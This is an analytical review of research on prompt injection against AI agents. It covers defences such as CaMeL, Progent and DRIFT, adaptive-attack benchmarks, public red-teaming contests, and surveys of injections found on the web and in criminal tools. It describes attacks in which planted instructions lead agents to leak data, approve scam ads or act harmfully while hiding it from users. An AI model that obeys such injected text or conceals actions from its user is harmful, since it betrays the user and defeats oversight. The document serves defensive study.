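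CaMeL impressed people who had been pessimistic about prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years and thought CaMeL was an exception. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called it an important advance.

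*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. The paper's designs therefore give up some usefulness for security by limiting what an agent can do.

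### Old principles and old tests

Narisetty and colleagues worry in their June 2026 paper that these defences are repeating an old mistake, but they also explain why the designs are promising. They trace the designs to three ideas from the 1970s.

A reference monitor is software that checks every action against a set of rules. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. In one version of Kenneth Biba's model of data integrity, a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust, and no program may change anything above its own level. Under these rules, an agent that has just read a stranger's web page can't authorise a payment on its own.

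CaMeL combines a monitor with labels that record where data came from. Progent, which Narisetty's team tested, applies least privilege by checking the name and details of each tool call against rules. Critics of adversarial example research had asked for these computer security practices, which resemble the separation of data from commands that brought SQL injection under control.

New defences such as CaMeL and Progent were nevertheless tested mostly against attacks that predated them. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Progent's developers reported that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%.

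Narisetty and colleagues overstate this in their abstract when they say that every such defence had been validated only on static benchmarks. They acknowledge later in the paper that Progent's developers had built adaptive attacks against the part of the system most open to manipulation, a language model that updates the rules as the agent works. These attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. However, no outsiders had run a demanding test that covered several defences.

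Narisetty and colleagues' own adaptive attack also targeted that language model, by presenting the harmful action as a routine step. It did worse than the ordinary attack, perhaps because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In this test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about fifteen times as many calls to a language model per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, so they had a commercial reason to favour it. They nevertheless call its strength against a serious attacker unproven.

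### Testing the rules adaptively

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing test. It tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that could see only how often each injection succeeded. The attack ran for only six rounds. In each round, a language model studied the best attempts so far, guessed why the others had failed and wrote a new injection.

Filters did badly against it. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% with the static attack to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. Controls outside the model worked better. The rate rose from 2.6% to only 6.4% against DRIFT, which combines a fixed plan with a language model that checks for suspicious instructions, and it reached 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

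Ma and colleagues then sorted the user tasks by how much the user had left open. A request to change an address to a given street specifies everything. A request to pay the bill in a file specifies the action but not the payee or the amount. A request to do everything on an online to-do list doesn't specify the action, so whoever can edit the list can tell the agent what to do, and an injection can look exactly like an item on the list. The attack got past PIGuard in 54.2% of cases when the request left the action open and 17.3% when it specified everything. For Progent and DRIFT, the rate was at most 11% in every group.

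This is the best evidence so far that the new defences aren't failing as the old ones did, but it is limited because the attacker had few resources and didn't know which defence it faced. Nasr's team got past PIGuard 71% of the time, though on a different model. A well-funded attacker who knew CaMeL's rules could look for mistakes in them, or for side channels, which are indirect ways of leaking information. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such channels.

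### Secure because it does nothing

The static benchmark had another weakness that affected these defences more. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence that fixes the plan in advance loses little on the other 91. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so a defence can ignore every instruction it finds without much harm.

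They built 60 tasks that all require new planning and include helpful instructions. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Type | User tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
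| Progent | Rules for each tool call | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plan made in advance, adjusted later | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Program written in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o. The comparison is harsh because the team chose only tasks that a fixed program can't handle. The team also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removes one of CaMeL's safeguards against doing too little. Many real tasks are routine enough for a fixed plan. But a reader of only the AgentDojo results would have expected CaMeL to complete nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent.

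Of the controls outside the model, DRIFT preserved the most usefulness. Three of the AgentDyn researchers, Li, Zhang and Xiao, had also helped develop DRIFT, but they don't present it as a solution. They conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use.

AgentDyn made the tasks more realistic but kept the static attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, yet they recommend training the model as a more practical approach because MetaSecAlign completed 55% of the tasks and let through only 9.0% of attacks. An adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign in 96% of their test cases, which undermines that recommendation.

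### Where the boundary goes

A rule outside the model protects only what it covers, and it depends on somebody labelling data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues consider this labelling underspecified in every system they surveyed. For example, most systems trust whatever the user types, even though a user may paste in text from a stranger.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar problem when several agents work together. An injection in a tool's output reached two CaMeL agents, which correctly treated it as untrusted data. An email agent's planning model then read the same injection directly, as a trusted instruction, and sent private information to the attacker. Each agent had the same protection, but the system as a whole didn't track where the text came from.

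Controls adapted to an existing agent can also lose the parts that made them work. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that run commands on a computer. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success across five models. The CaMeL version checked commands against a policy drawn from the user's request, but it left out the full system's custom interpreter and quarantined model. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to its own adaptations.

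Some prompt injections cause harm without making the agent take any action. A planted document can lead an agent to write a misleading summary, which rules about payments or emails do not prevent. CaMeL's developers explicitly left such attacks out of its scope. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had listed slanted summaries among the threats to users, so the most secure designs cover only part of the original threat model.

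### Competitions and newer benchmarks

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results appeared in March 2026, invited the public to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios involving tools, programming and computer use. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made over 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

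Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended. One type of attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with little change. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such contests are valuable for testing models that already resist known attacks.

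The success rate also depends on the choice of denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the competition, counts 271,588 chats but only 67,634 submissions, because participants could try several times before submitting. The overall success rate is 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions.

An attack success rate measured on a model also can't be applied to a product that contains it. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the Arena was the rate for a single attempt. In programming environments, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues. Yet an attacker with a hundred attempts succeeded only 1.4% of the time against Anthropic's browser agent running on that model. The attackers, tasks and safeguards all differed, so these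 figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

Jain and colleagues let an AI attacker continue for 15 rounds in the 21 scenarios of *Adaptive Adversaries*, learning from each response. Almost nothing succeeded on the first turn, but success rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% over the later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar averages, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, so the benchmark can't measure a defence that notices repeated attempts and shuts the attacker out. Evtimov and colleagues had considered this kind of defence one of the main advantages of a whole system.

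StakeBench, a benchmark for agents that use websites, measures whom an attack harms. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) reports 3,168 runs under attack with four combinations of agent and model. Attacks that harmed the user often did not disrupt the requested task, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. Attacks on sellers were the most likely to succeed, and most successful attacks also harmed the platform. These results are closer to what Gilmer and colleagues had wanted than one overall success rate, because they connect each attack to a victim and a loss.

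### More attacks and a weaker defence

Companies often feed successful attacks from such tests back into training, assuming that training on more of them will make an agent safer. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH tested this assumption in November 2026, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

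| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after training, on 40 hard tasks | 47.5% hijacked | 27.5% hijacked |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think PISmith mostly kept finding the same few tricks in different words. Both attackers had checks to encourage variety, but these measured wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

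The comparison is with a model trained on fewer attacks, so it doesn't show that training made an agent worse than no training. The difference is also only 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the two collections differed in more than size. Still, there is separate evidence that automated attackers narrow their methods. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for success and measured how varied its attacks were. After 12 rounds of training, the attacks kept between 61% and 63% of their original variety in each of three runs.

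The Waterloo team's system, PIPETTE, addresses this by counting techniques instead of attacks. It gives the attacker an extra reward for succeeding with a new technique, then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the resulting agents, and attackers with about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. *AutoPI* (2026) also designs its automated attacker to look for substantially different attacks, because a developer learns about only one weakness from a thousand versions of the same trick.

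### From a simulation to a real system

Even a good agent test covers only part of a product. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, try to assess everything at once, using a hospital assistant as their example. They start from something an attacker might want, such as patients' records, and draw a tree of the ways to get it. The tree includes stolen passwords and intercepted connections as well as prompt injection. Each step gets the exploitability score from CVSS, the standard rating for software flaws:

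exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors describe where the attacker has to be, how complicated the step is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do something. Easier steps score higher. Where the attacker has a choice of steps, the tree takes the highest score, and where every step is necessary, it takes the lowest. Suppose an attacker can get in by one route that scores 2.8 or another that scores 1.6, and must then complete an injection that scores 2.1:

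min(max(2.8, 1.6), 2.1) = 2.1

Closing the easier route lowers the result to 1.6, while closing the harder one doesn't change it. A hospital can use this method to compare a better filter with a better login system, which it can't do with an attack success rate. In the example, many threats passed through a few shared points where a single control could interrupt them.

The arithmetic is crude because two necessary steps that each score 2.1 give the same result as one such step, although an attacker has to succeed at both. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran no attacks on the assistant, so they based the scores on comparisons with published flaws in other software.

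A more basic objection to all simulated tests is that they leave out details that often determine whether an attack works in a real system. An outsider may be unable to start the agent, its access key may cover only one project, or a firewall may stop the data from leaving. A simulation without these obstacles exaggerates the danger. It can also miss dangers that come from ordinary software around the model. For example, a chat program may automatically load images from web addresses the model has written, and so send private data to whoever owns the address. On this view, researchers should examine real flaws one at a time and report exactly what happened, including failed attempts.

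In one AgentDojo task, the injection appears in the main text of a harmless person's own website, which an outsider normally couldn't edit. AgentDyn restricts the attacker to the page's advertising banner. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran agents on a real virtual machine with working email, chat, web and cryptocurrency accounts that the team controlled. A filter combined with a check before each tool call stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex, and the agent could still do its ordinary work.

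The objection is right that a 5% attack success rate on AgentDojo isn't the chance that a particular company will lose data. But incident analysis can't replace benchmarks, because it covers only known flaws in existing systems and can't show whether one defence is better than another under the same conditions. AgentDojo's fixed tasks and automatic checks allowed one team to discover that a filter had a 28% failure rate despite its perfect score, and another to discover that CaMeL stopped working when tasks became unpredictable.

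Testers are starting to combine the two approaches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest in which Gray Swan pays people to find indirect prompt injections in production agent harnesses, the software that companies deploy around their models. Participants have to get past whatever safeguards are in place, including ones that no benchmark simulates.

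## What attackers outside research have done

Prize competitions show what attackers can do when they are invited to break agents. Gilmer and colleagues had asked whether anyone outside research wanted to attack with adversarial images at all. For language models, there are now records that bear on this question, but they differ a lot in what they prove. A researcher's demonstration on a product proves that an attack is possible. An injection on a live web page, or a tool on sale in a criminal forum, proves that somebody has tried an attack or expects others to. Only an incident with a confirmed loss proves that an attack hurt anyone. By late 2026, researchers had published many demonstrations and thousands of recorded attempts, but very few confirmed losses.

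### Demonstrations on deployed products

Researchers have successfully attacked real products since 2023, when Greshake's team got Bing Chat to follow instructions on a web page. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had let the agent act without asking first.

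The attack on Claude for Chrome involved no injected text, although Constantin presents all four attacks as examples of one shared flaw. The malicious extension faked a click by the user, and Claude's extension didn't check that the click was genuine. This is an ordinary software bug, like the ones Microsoft's researchers found in the code around their models, and no test of the model would have revealed it. The attacker must first get an extension onto the victim's computer. Manifold's result shows what such an attacker could do, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

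### Instructions planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest count of real attempts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the team reviewed the matches and found that more than half of those in the archive were harmless text of this kind. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other databases, which list machines connected to the internet, raised the total to 15,387. The team sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some have more than one.

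| Apparent purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers instead of a summary |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Don't train on this page |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | Write only positive reviews |
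| Steal data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Many of the people who placed these injections are hard to call attackers. Website operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the archive on their own sites, and a large share seem to be aimed at crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Greshake and colleagues described an outsider who plants text to harm a user. Such outsiders appear in the records, but site owners who resent AI companies are much more common. Either may harm the user, since someone who asks for a summary of the page could get random numbers.

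Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page given in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that would have shown the instruction was invisible to human readers. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. In six cases a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

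Some of the low rates are misleading because the models were sometimes given a page's full code, which was often too long for them to produce a usable answer. The test also covered only summaries. An agent that can send email or make payments might follow injected instructions more or less often, but it would do more damage when it did.

### How serious the attempts are

In April 2026 Google reported on its own search of the same public archive. It used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI search results, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data, but they were crude, and Google describes one as a website author's experiment. Google found little sign that anyone was using even the data theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious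 injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen injections or many more.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's report alongside one published the same week by the security company Forcepoint, and described the open web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents. The Forcepoint report, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, is more alarming than Google's. Sewani examined ten injections on live sites and concluded that their shared templates suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari's team found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but saw no evidence of coordination. People copy well-known phrases from each other, so repetition is weak evidence that anyone organised the attacks.

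Sewani also writes that every case ends in a real-world action, yet gives no example of an agent that obeyed. Some of the ten look fairly harmless. One asks AI systems for a poem about corn. Another asks for a secret API key, a password that programs use, but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is hidden text that contestants must find, so the page may be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people from solving it with AI. A third looks more serious because it tells agents to send $5,000 to a particular payment account. Palo Alto Networks found the same site, and neither company reports that an agent paid. Adding the two companies' cases together would count this site twice.

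The most convincing attacker appears in *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. In December 2025 the team found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to make any AI system that reviewed advertisements approve this one. The attacker had a clear motive and a specific obstacle, like a spammer facing a filter. Gilmer and colleagues had looked for such a motive and obstacle among attackers who supposedly needed invisible changes to images, but had not found them. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad-checking agent in actual use.

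The most common purpose of the prompt injections in Unit 42's data, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% and attempts to get past content moderation 9.5%. These figures give mixed support to Unit 42's claim that criminals are actively "weaponizing" prompt injection. An attempt to destroy data is serious only if the agent that reads the prompt can delete something. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks worked, so it rated severity by what the attacker seemed to want.

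### When a supplier injects its customers' agents

In December 2026 a developer wrote on a Chinese forum that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had sent instructions to his AI agent in place of ordinary answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back his login name, his email address, the location of his code, and the agent's task and operating instructions, none of which his requests to the cloud service needed. He checked the connection's security certificate and it was valid, so the text probably came from Alibaba Cloud and not an impersonator.

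Alibaba Cloud confirmed it had sent the prompts. It called them a security measure against suspected automated abuse, said a high rate of requests had triggered them, and promised to stop sending them. That explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text after a single request. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

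This attempt has no known victim, but it fits poorly with threat models that divide people into a trusted user and untrusted strangers. The customer had chosen this supplier and was using its official tool. A valid certificate proves who sent a message, but not that an agent should obey it. Any defence that accepts text because it comes from a reputable source would have let these instructions through.

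### Tools for sale

Criminals have started to sell software for prompt injection. *Notes from Underground*, a 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools advertised on closed forums at prices starting at about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for an AI assistant, for example to send the victim's files to the attacker. Calendar invitations can be especially useful to attackers because an assistant may read them before the victim accepts them.

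Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that one of the sample PDFs would work, given where the seller put the text. The advertisement shows that the seller expects customers, but it doesn't prove that anybody bought the tool or used it successfully.

Proofpoint speculates that criminals haven't attacked AI systems on a large scale because deceiving people still works so well. This is the stop sign objection applied to prompt injection, since an attacker who can trick an employee with an ordinary fake email has little reason to trick the employee's AI assistant. Proofpoint expects that to change as companies deploy more agents. Google agrees, and adds that agents are becoming more valuable targets while automation makes attacks cheaper. Both are forecasts, and both depend on changes in the attacker's costs and rewards.

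The evidence on jailbreaks is less direct. Many criminals seem to prefer a tool that never refuses. Rapid7, a security company, describes one whose selling points were uncensored output and ease of access, and says many criminal buyers claim to value such convenience most. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a service called MessiahGPT, advertised in July 2026, promised to write malware and software exploits. A buyer of such a service doesn't need to know any jailbreaks, but the seller might, because the product could be either a retrained open model or a jailbroken commercial one, and the advertisement doesn't reveal which. Rapid7 also warns that outsiders have verified little of what the sellers claim. Sophos has seen more offers to hire or team up with AI specialists since January 2026, including posts that sought prompt engineers. Some of that work may be jailbreaking, though the posts don't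 prove it.

### The Binance theft

The clearest large loss in which an AI system played a part is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarises the company's first report. North Korean hackers began in June. They used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to break into two engineers' computers, then took the money through a third engineer's computer.

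Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that Binance's own AI tool had helped the hackers get into two more engineers' machines on 20 October. He considers this the only new element. The other steps he listed included a malicious file, reused passwords or other credentials, and an overly broad permission, and he said none of them required AI.

Segal doesn't explain how the hackers got the AI tool to help them. They may have planted instructions in something it read, which would be prompt injection, or they may have used it like any other internal program, through an account they had already taken over. The theft is therefore a confirmed loss involving an AI tool, but prompt injection isn't confirmed as the cause. It does support the critics' advice to examine whole systems, because the AI tool was involved in only one of the attack's many steps, and the defenders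 could have stopped the attack at many others. Segal's main recommendation, which doesn't concern AI, is that engineers run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards.

In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), Darktrace reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection itself as of May. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it had no commercial reason to understate the number.

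### Whether anyone used optimised attacks

None of these surveys identified an injection produced by gradient search or by the automated searches researchers run against defences. In 99% of Khodayari's cases, the text was a plain instruction to the model to abandon its task. Of the methods Unit 42 saw for getting past a model's safeguards, it classified 85.2% as social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the instruction as a security update. Apruzzese and colleagues had found a similar pattern among phishers before language models, who blurred logos and apparently did not use gradients.

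The scam page for military glasses was the most elaborate. It used invisible characters, several kinds of encoding and several languages, and the scammer had labelled the techniques in the code. The scammer seems to have been working through a list of known tricks. Because the scammer probably couldn't see how the ad reviewer responded, putting 24 injections on one page may also have been a sensible, cheap substitute for 24 separate attempts.

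The web surveys could hardly have found an optimised attack. Khodayari's team, Google and Forcepoint all began by searching for familiar phrases, and a string of gibberish tuned to a particular model contains none of them. If an archive held 100 crude injections and 100 optimised ones, and the search found 90 of the crude ones and none of the others, the researchers would see only crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present their count as a lower limit. Their search would also miss instructions inside images, most instructions in other languages, and injections shown only to AI agents.

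Proofpoint's evidence came from criminal forums rather than a phrase search, and the tools on sale there also hid plain commands, for instance as white text on a white background. This makes it more likely that crude methods are the norm, though an attacker with a better method might keep it off the market.

### Successes that nobody reports

A successful prompt injection can be very hard to notice. Participants in Gray Swan's competition carried out thousands of attacks that the agent hid from the user. In a real attack, a user whose assistant forwards a file without mentioning it and then finishes the requested task sees nothing wrong to report. If the stolen file later leads to a break-in, investigators may never trace it back to the assistant, and a company that does may prefer not to publish the finding.

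Failed attempts, by contrast, can stay on public web pages for years. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in their archive sample, and 65.8% of the copies they could retrieve from a year earlier already contained an injection. The easiest attacks to count are therefore public ones that the attackers never improved. The surveys mostly leave out private emails, internal documents and social media, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to plant instructions.

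Security companies' reports are also biased, because the companies report what their products detect and benefit when it sounds dangerous. The reports can exaggerate the threat, for example by counting a prank as an attack, and can also understate it, because they leave out attacks the products miss. The small number of confirmed victims could mean that prompt injection rarely works outside research, or that it often works unnoticed.

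Companies that run agents are in the best position to find out which is true, because they can record what an agent read and what it did next. They would learn more about real attackers from a random sample of agent sessions, including ones no filter flagged, than from another search for familiar phrases.

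## Whether the place of publication made a difference

The attacks investigators have found outside research are much cruder than the ones researchers study, and some people suspect this is partly because of the conferences where researchers publish. Computer scientists present much of their best work at large annual conferences, where reviewers from the field decide which papers to accept. Work on attacking AI mostly goes to three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the four leading security conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS).

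Perhaps machine learning reviewers reward a better score on a shared benchmark, while security reviewers ask who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. If so, researchers who moved from images to chatbots but kept submitting to the same conferences would have had little reason to change their habits.

### How a benchmark could crowd out the attacker

The place of publication could plausibly have influenced what researchers wrote. A reviewer can quickly compare two defences evaluated on the same test. A paper about an attacker who wants one hospital's patient records takes much more work to judge, because no earlier result is directly comparable. Researchers notice which kinds of papers are accepted and write more of them.

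Similarly, Neel Jain and colleagues write in *Baseline Defenses* that the limit on pixel changes was useful at first for comparing results, but led academics to concentrate on aspects of the problem that "have now outlived their usefulness". They add that mainstream researchers see little value in an image defence that fails against a white-box attacker who makes norm-bounded changes, whatever else the defence might do.

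The history of the field also seems to support the suspicion. When Gilmer and colleagues wrote that research on image defences had few close links to older security work, they cited *Wild Patterns*, a review by Biggio and Roli (2017) at the University of Cagliari. Biggio and Roli trace the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple spam filter while leaving it readable.

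Biggio's group and Szegedy's group later discovered independently that gradients could produce inputs that fool a model, but they had different goals. Biggio's group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors. Szegedy's group wanted to understand what neural networks had learned, so it looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label. It expected obvious changes to the background or the object's shape, and was surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

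The small change was therefore a way to measure how sensitive a network was, and had nothing to do with what attackers want. According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception in later work was that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. An attacker who can change an input by a certain amount would rather make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer than stop at the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a model's accuracy against how much the attacker can change the input, because the more accurate of two models may become the less accurate one under a strong attack.

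### Security researchers made similar mistakes

The same history gives less reason to blame machine learning conferences than it first seems to. Biggio and Roli complain that recent papers treat 2014 as the start of the field, but their examples are eight papers from computer security and three from computer vision. Their group presented attacks on model training at ICML in 2012 and 2015 (Biggio, 2023). NeurIPS, then called NIPS, held a workshop on machine learning and computer security in 2007. Researchers in the older tradition were therefore already taking part in machine learning conferences before the image work began.

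Security researchers also tested defences badly. Biggio and Roli describe a detector of malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov presented in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov attacked it themselves, and their most aggressive method got only 0.025% of malicious files past one version. They guessed that the detector was robust because it used a nonlinear rule to separate good files from bad ones, but their attack was suited to linear detectors. Biggio's group then got past detectors of this kind by following the gradient of the nonlinear rule, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that PDF detectors were vulnerable. Malware researchers, who deal with real attackers, had thus tested a defence with an unsuitable attack, the same mistake that Athalye and colleagues exposed in image defences in 2018.

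*Wild Patterns* gives only a few examples, but a later review suggests that such problems were common. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), six researchers examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, all published at the four leading security conferences over ten years. More than half had an inappropriate threat model in at least part of the work, and more than half tested at least part of it only in the laboratory. The researchers chose papers to cover a variety of topics, so these shares may not hold for all papers at those conferences, but security reviewers did accept papers with poor threat models.

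The count by Apruzzese and colleagues is consistent with this. The same four conferences accepted 1,549 papers between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 were about attacking or defending machine learning, and few of those tested a real system.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

All of this concerns work from before chatbots became popular. The most detailed evidence on newer work comes from *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). The team searched by keyword through the 2023 and 2024 papers at the four leading security conferences and at four leading software engineering conferences. They found more than 1,000 candidates and kept the 72 that depended on a language model. Just over half of these study the security or safety of language models, and the rest use language models for tasks such as finding flaws in code.

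Fifteen researchers looked for nine pitfalls, problems that can make a result misleading or impossible to repeat. Two of them read each paper independently, then compared their ratings. They could mark a pitfall as present, partly present, or likely present when the evidence was strong but indirect. The counts below include all three ratings.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't identify the exact version of the model | 62 |
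| The model may have seen the test data during training | 47 |
| The paper extends its claims to models it didn't test | 34 |
| Inputs are too long for the model, so part of them is lost | 24 |
| The prompt is too vague, or the same for every model | 23 |
| The model may rely on irrelevant features of the data | 22 |
| Nobody checked training data from the web for tampering | 20 |
| A language model labelled data or judged results without a check | 15 |
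| The model was trained on text from other language models | 10 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present, and they acknowledged only 15.7% of the problems. The first finding sounds worse than it is, because 62 of the papers failed to identify a model exactly, and only the other ten had to have a different pitfall. The rule for identifying models was also strict. A paper failed if it left out a single detail, such as how far an open model had been compressed.

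The exact version of the model tested can matter a lot in research on attacks, as Evertz and colleagues showed. They put a secret key in each model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against the next, so a paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could report either figure. Compression raised the success rate against one copy of the open model CodeLlama from 18.2% to 69.5%, but lowered it against a copy of Llama 2 from 6.1% to 1.6%.

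Two other pitfalls are directly relevant to attacks and defences. A researcher who breaks a small open model may be wrong to claim that large commercial models have the same weakness, since attacks often fail to transfer. An unchecked judge model can misclassify failures as successes. Researchers were more aware of this judging problem than of any other pitfall, and acknowledged it in nine of the 15 papers it affected.

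*Chasing Shadows* can't settle whether the conference matters, because it examined no papers from machine learning conferences. It also pooled security papers with software engineering papers, whose reviewers may have different standards. More importantly, the suspicion was about the threat model, adaptive testing and the attacker's cost, and none of the nine pitfalls concerns these. A paper that named its models properly and handled its data well would pass even if the attacker it described couldn't exist. The study does show that publication at a security conference doesn't guarantee careful experiments.

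### Counts that compare the conferences

One count compares the two groups on adaptive testing, but for a different type of attack, the backdoor. An attacker plants hidden behaviour in a model during training and later sets it off with a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Of these, 133 came from five AI conferences, 48 came from the four security conferences, and two, on widely used older defences, came from elsewhere.

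About 67% of the security papers considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% of the AI papers. This is the best support for the suspicion so far, but the gap is small. With only 48 security papers, a difference this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if both groups were equally likely to consider an adaptive attacker.

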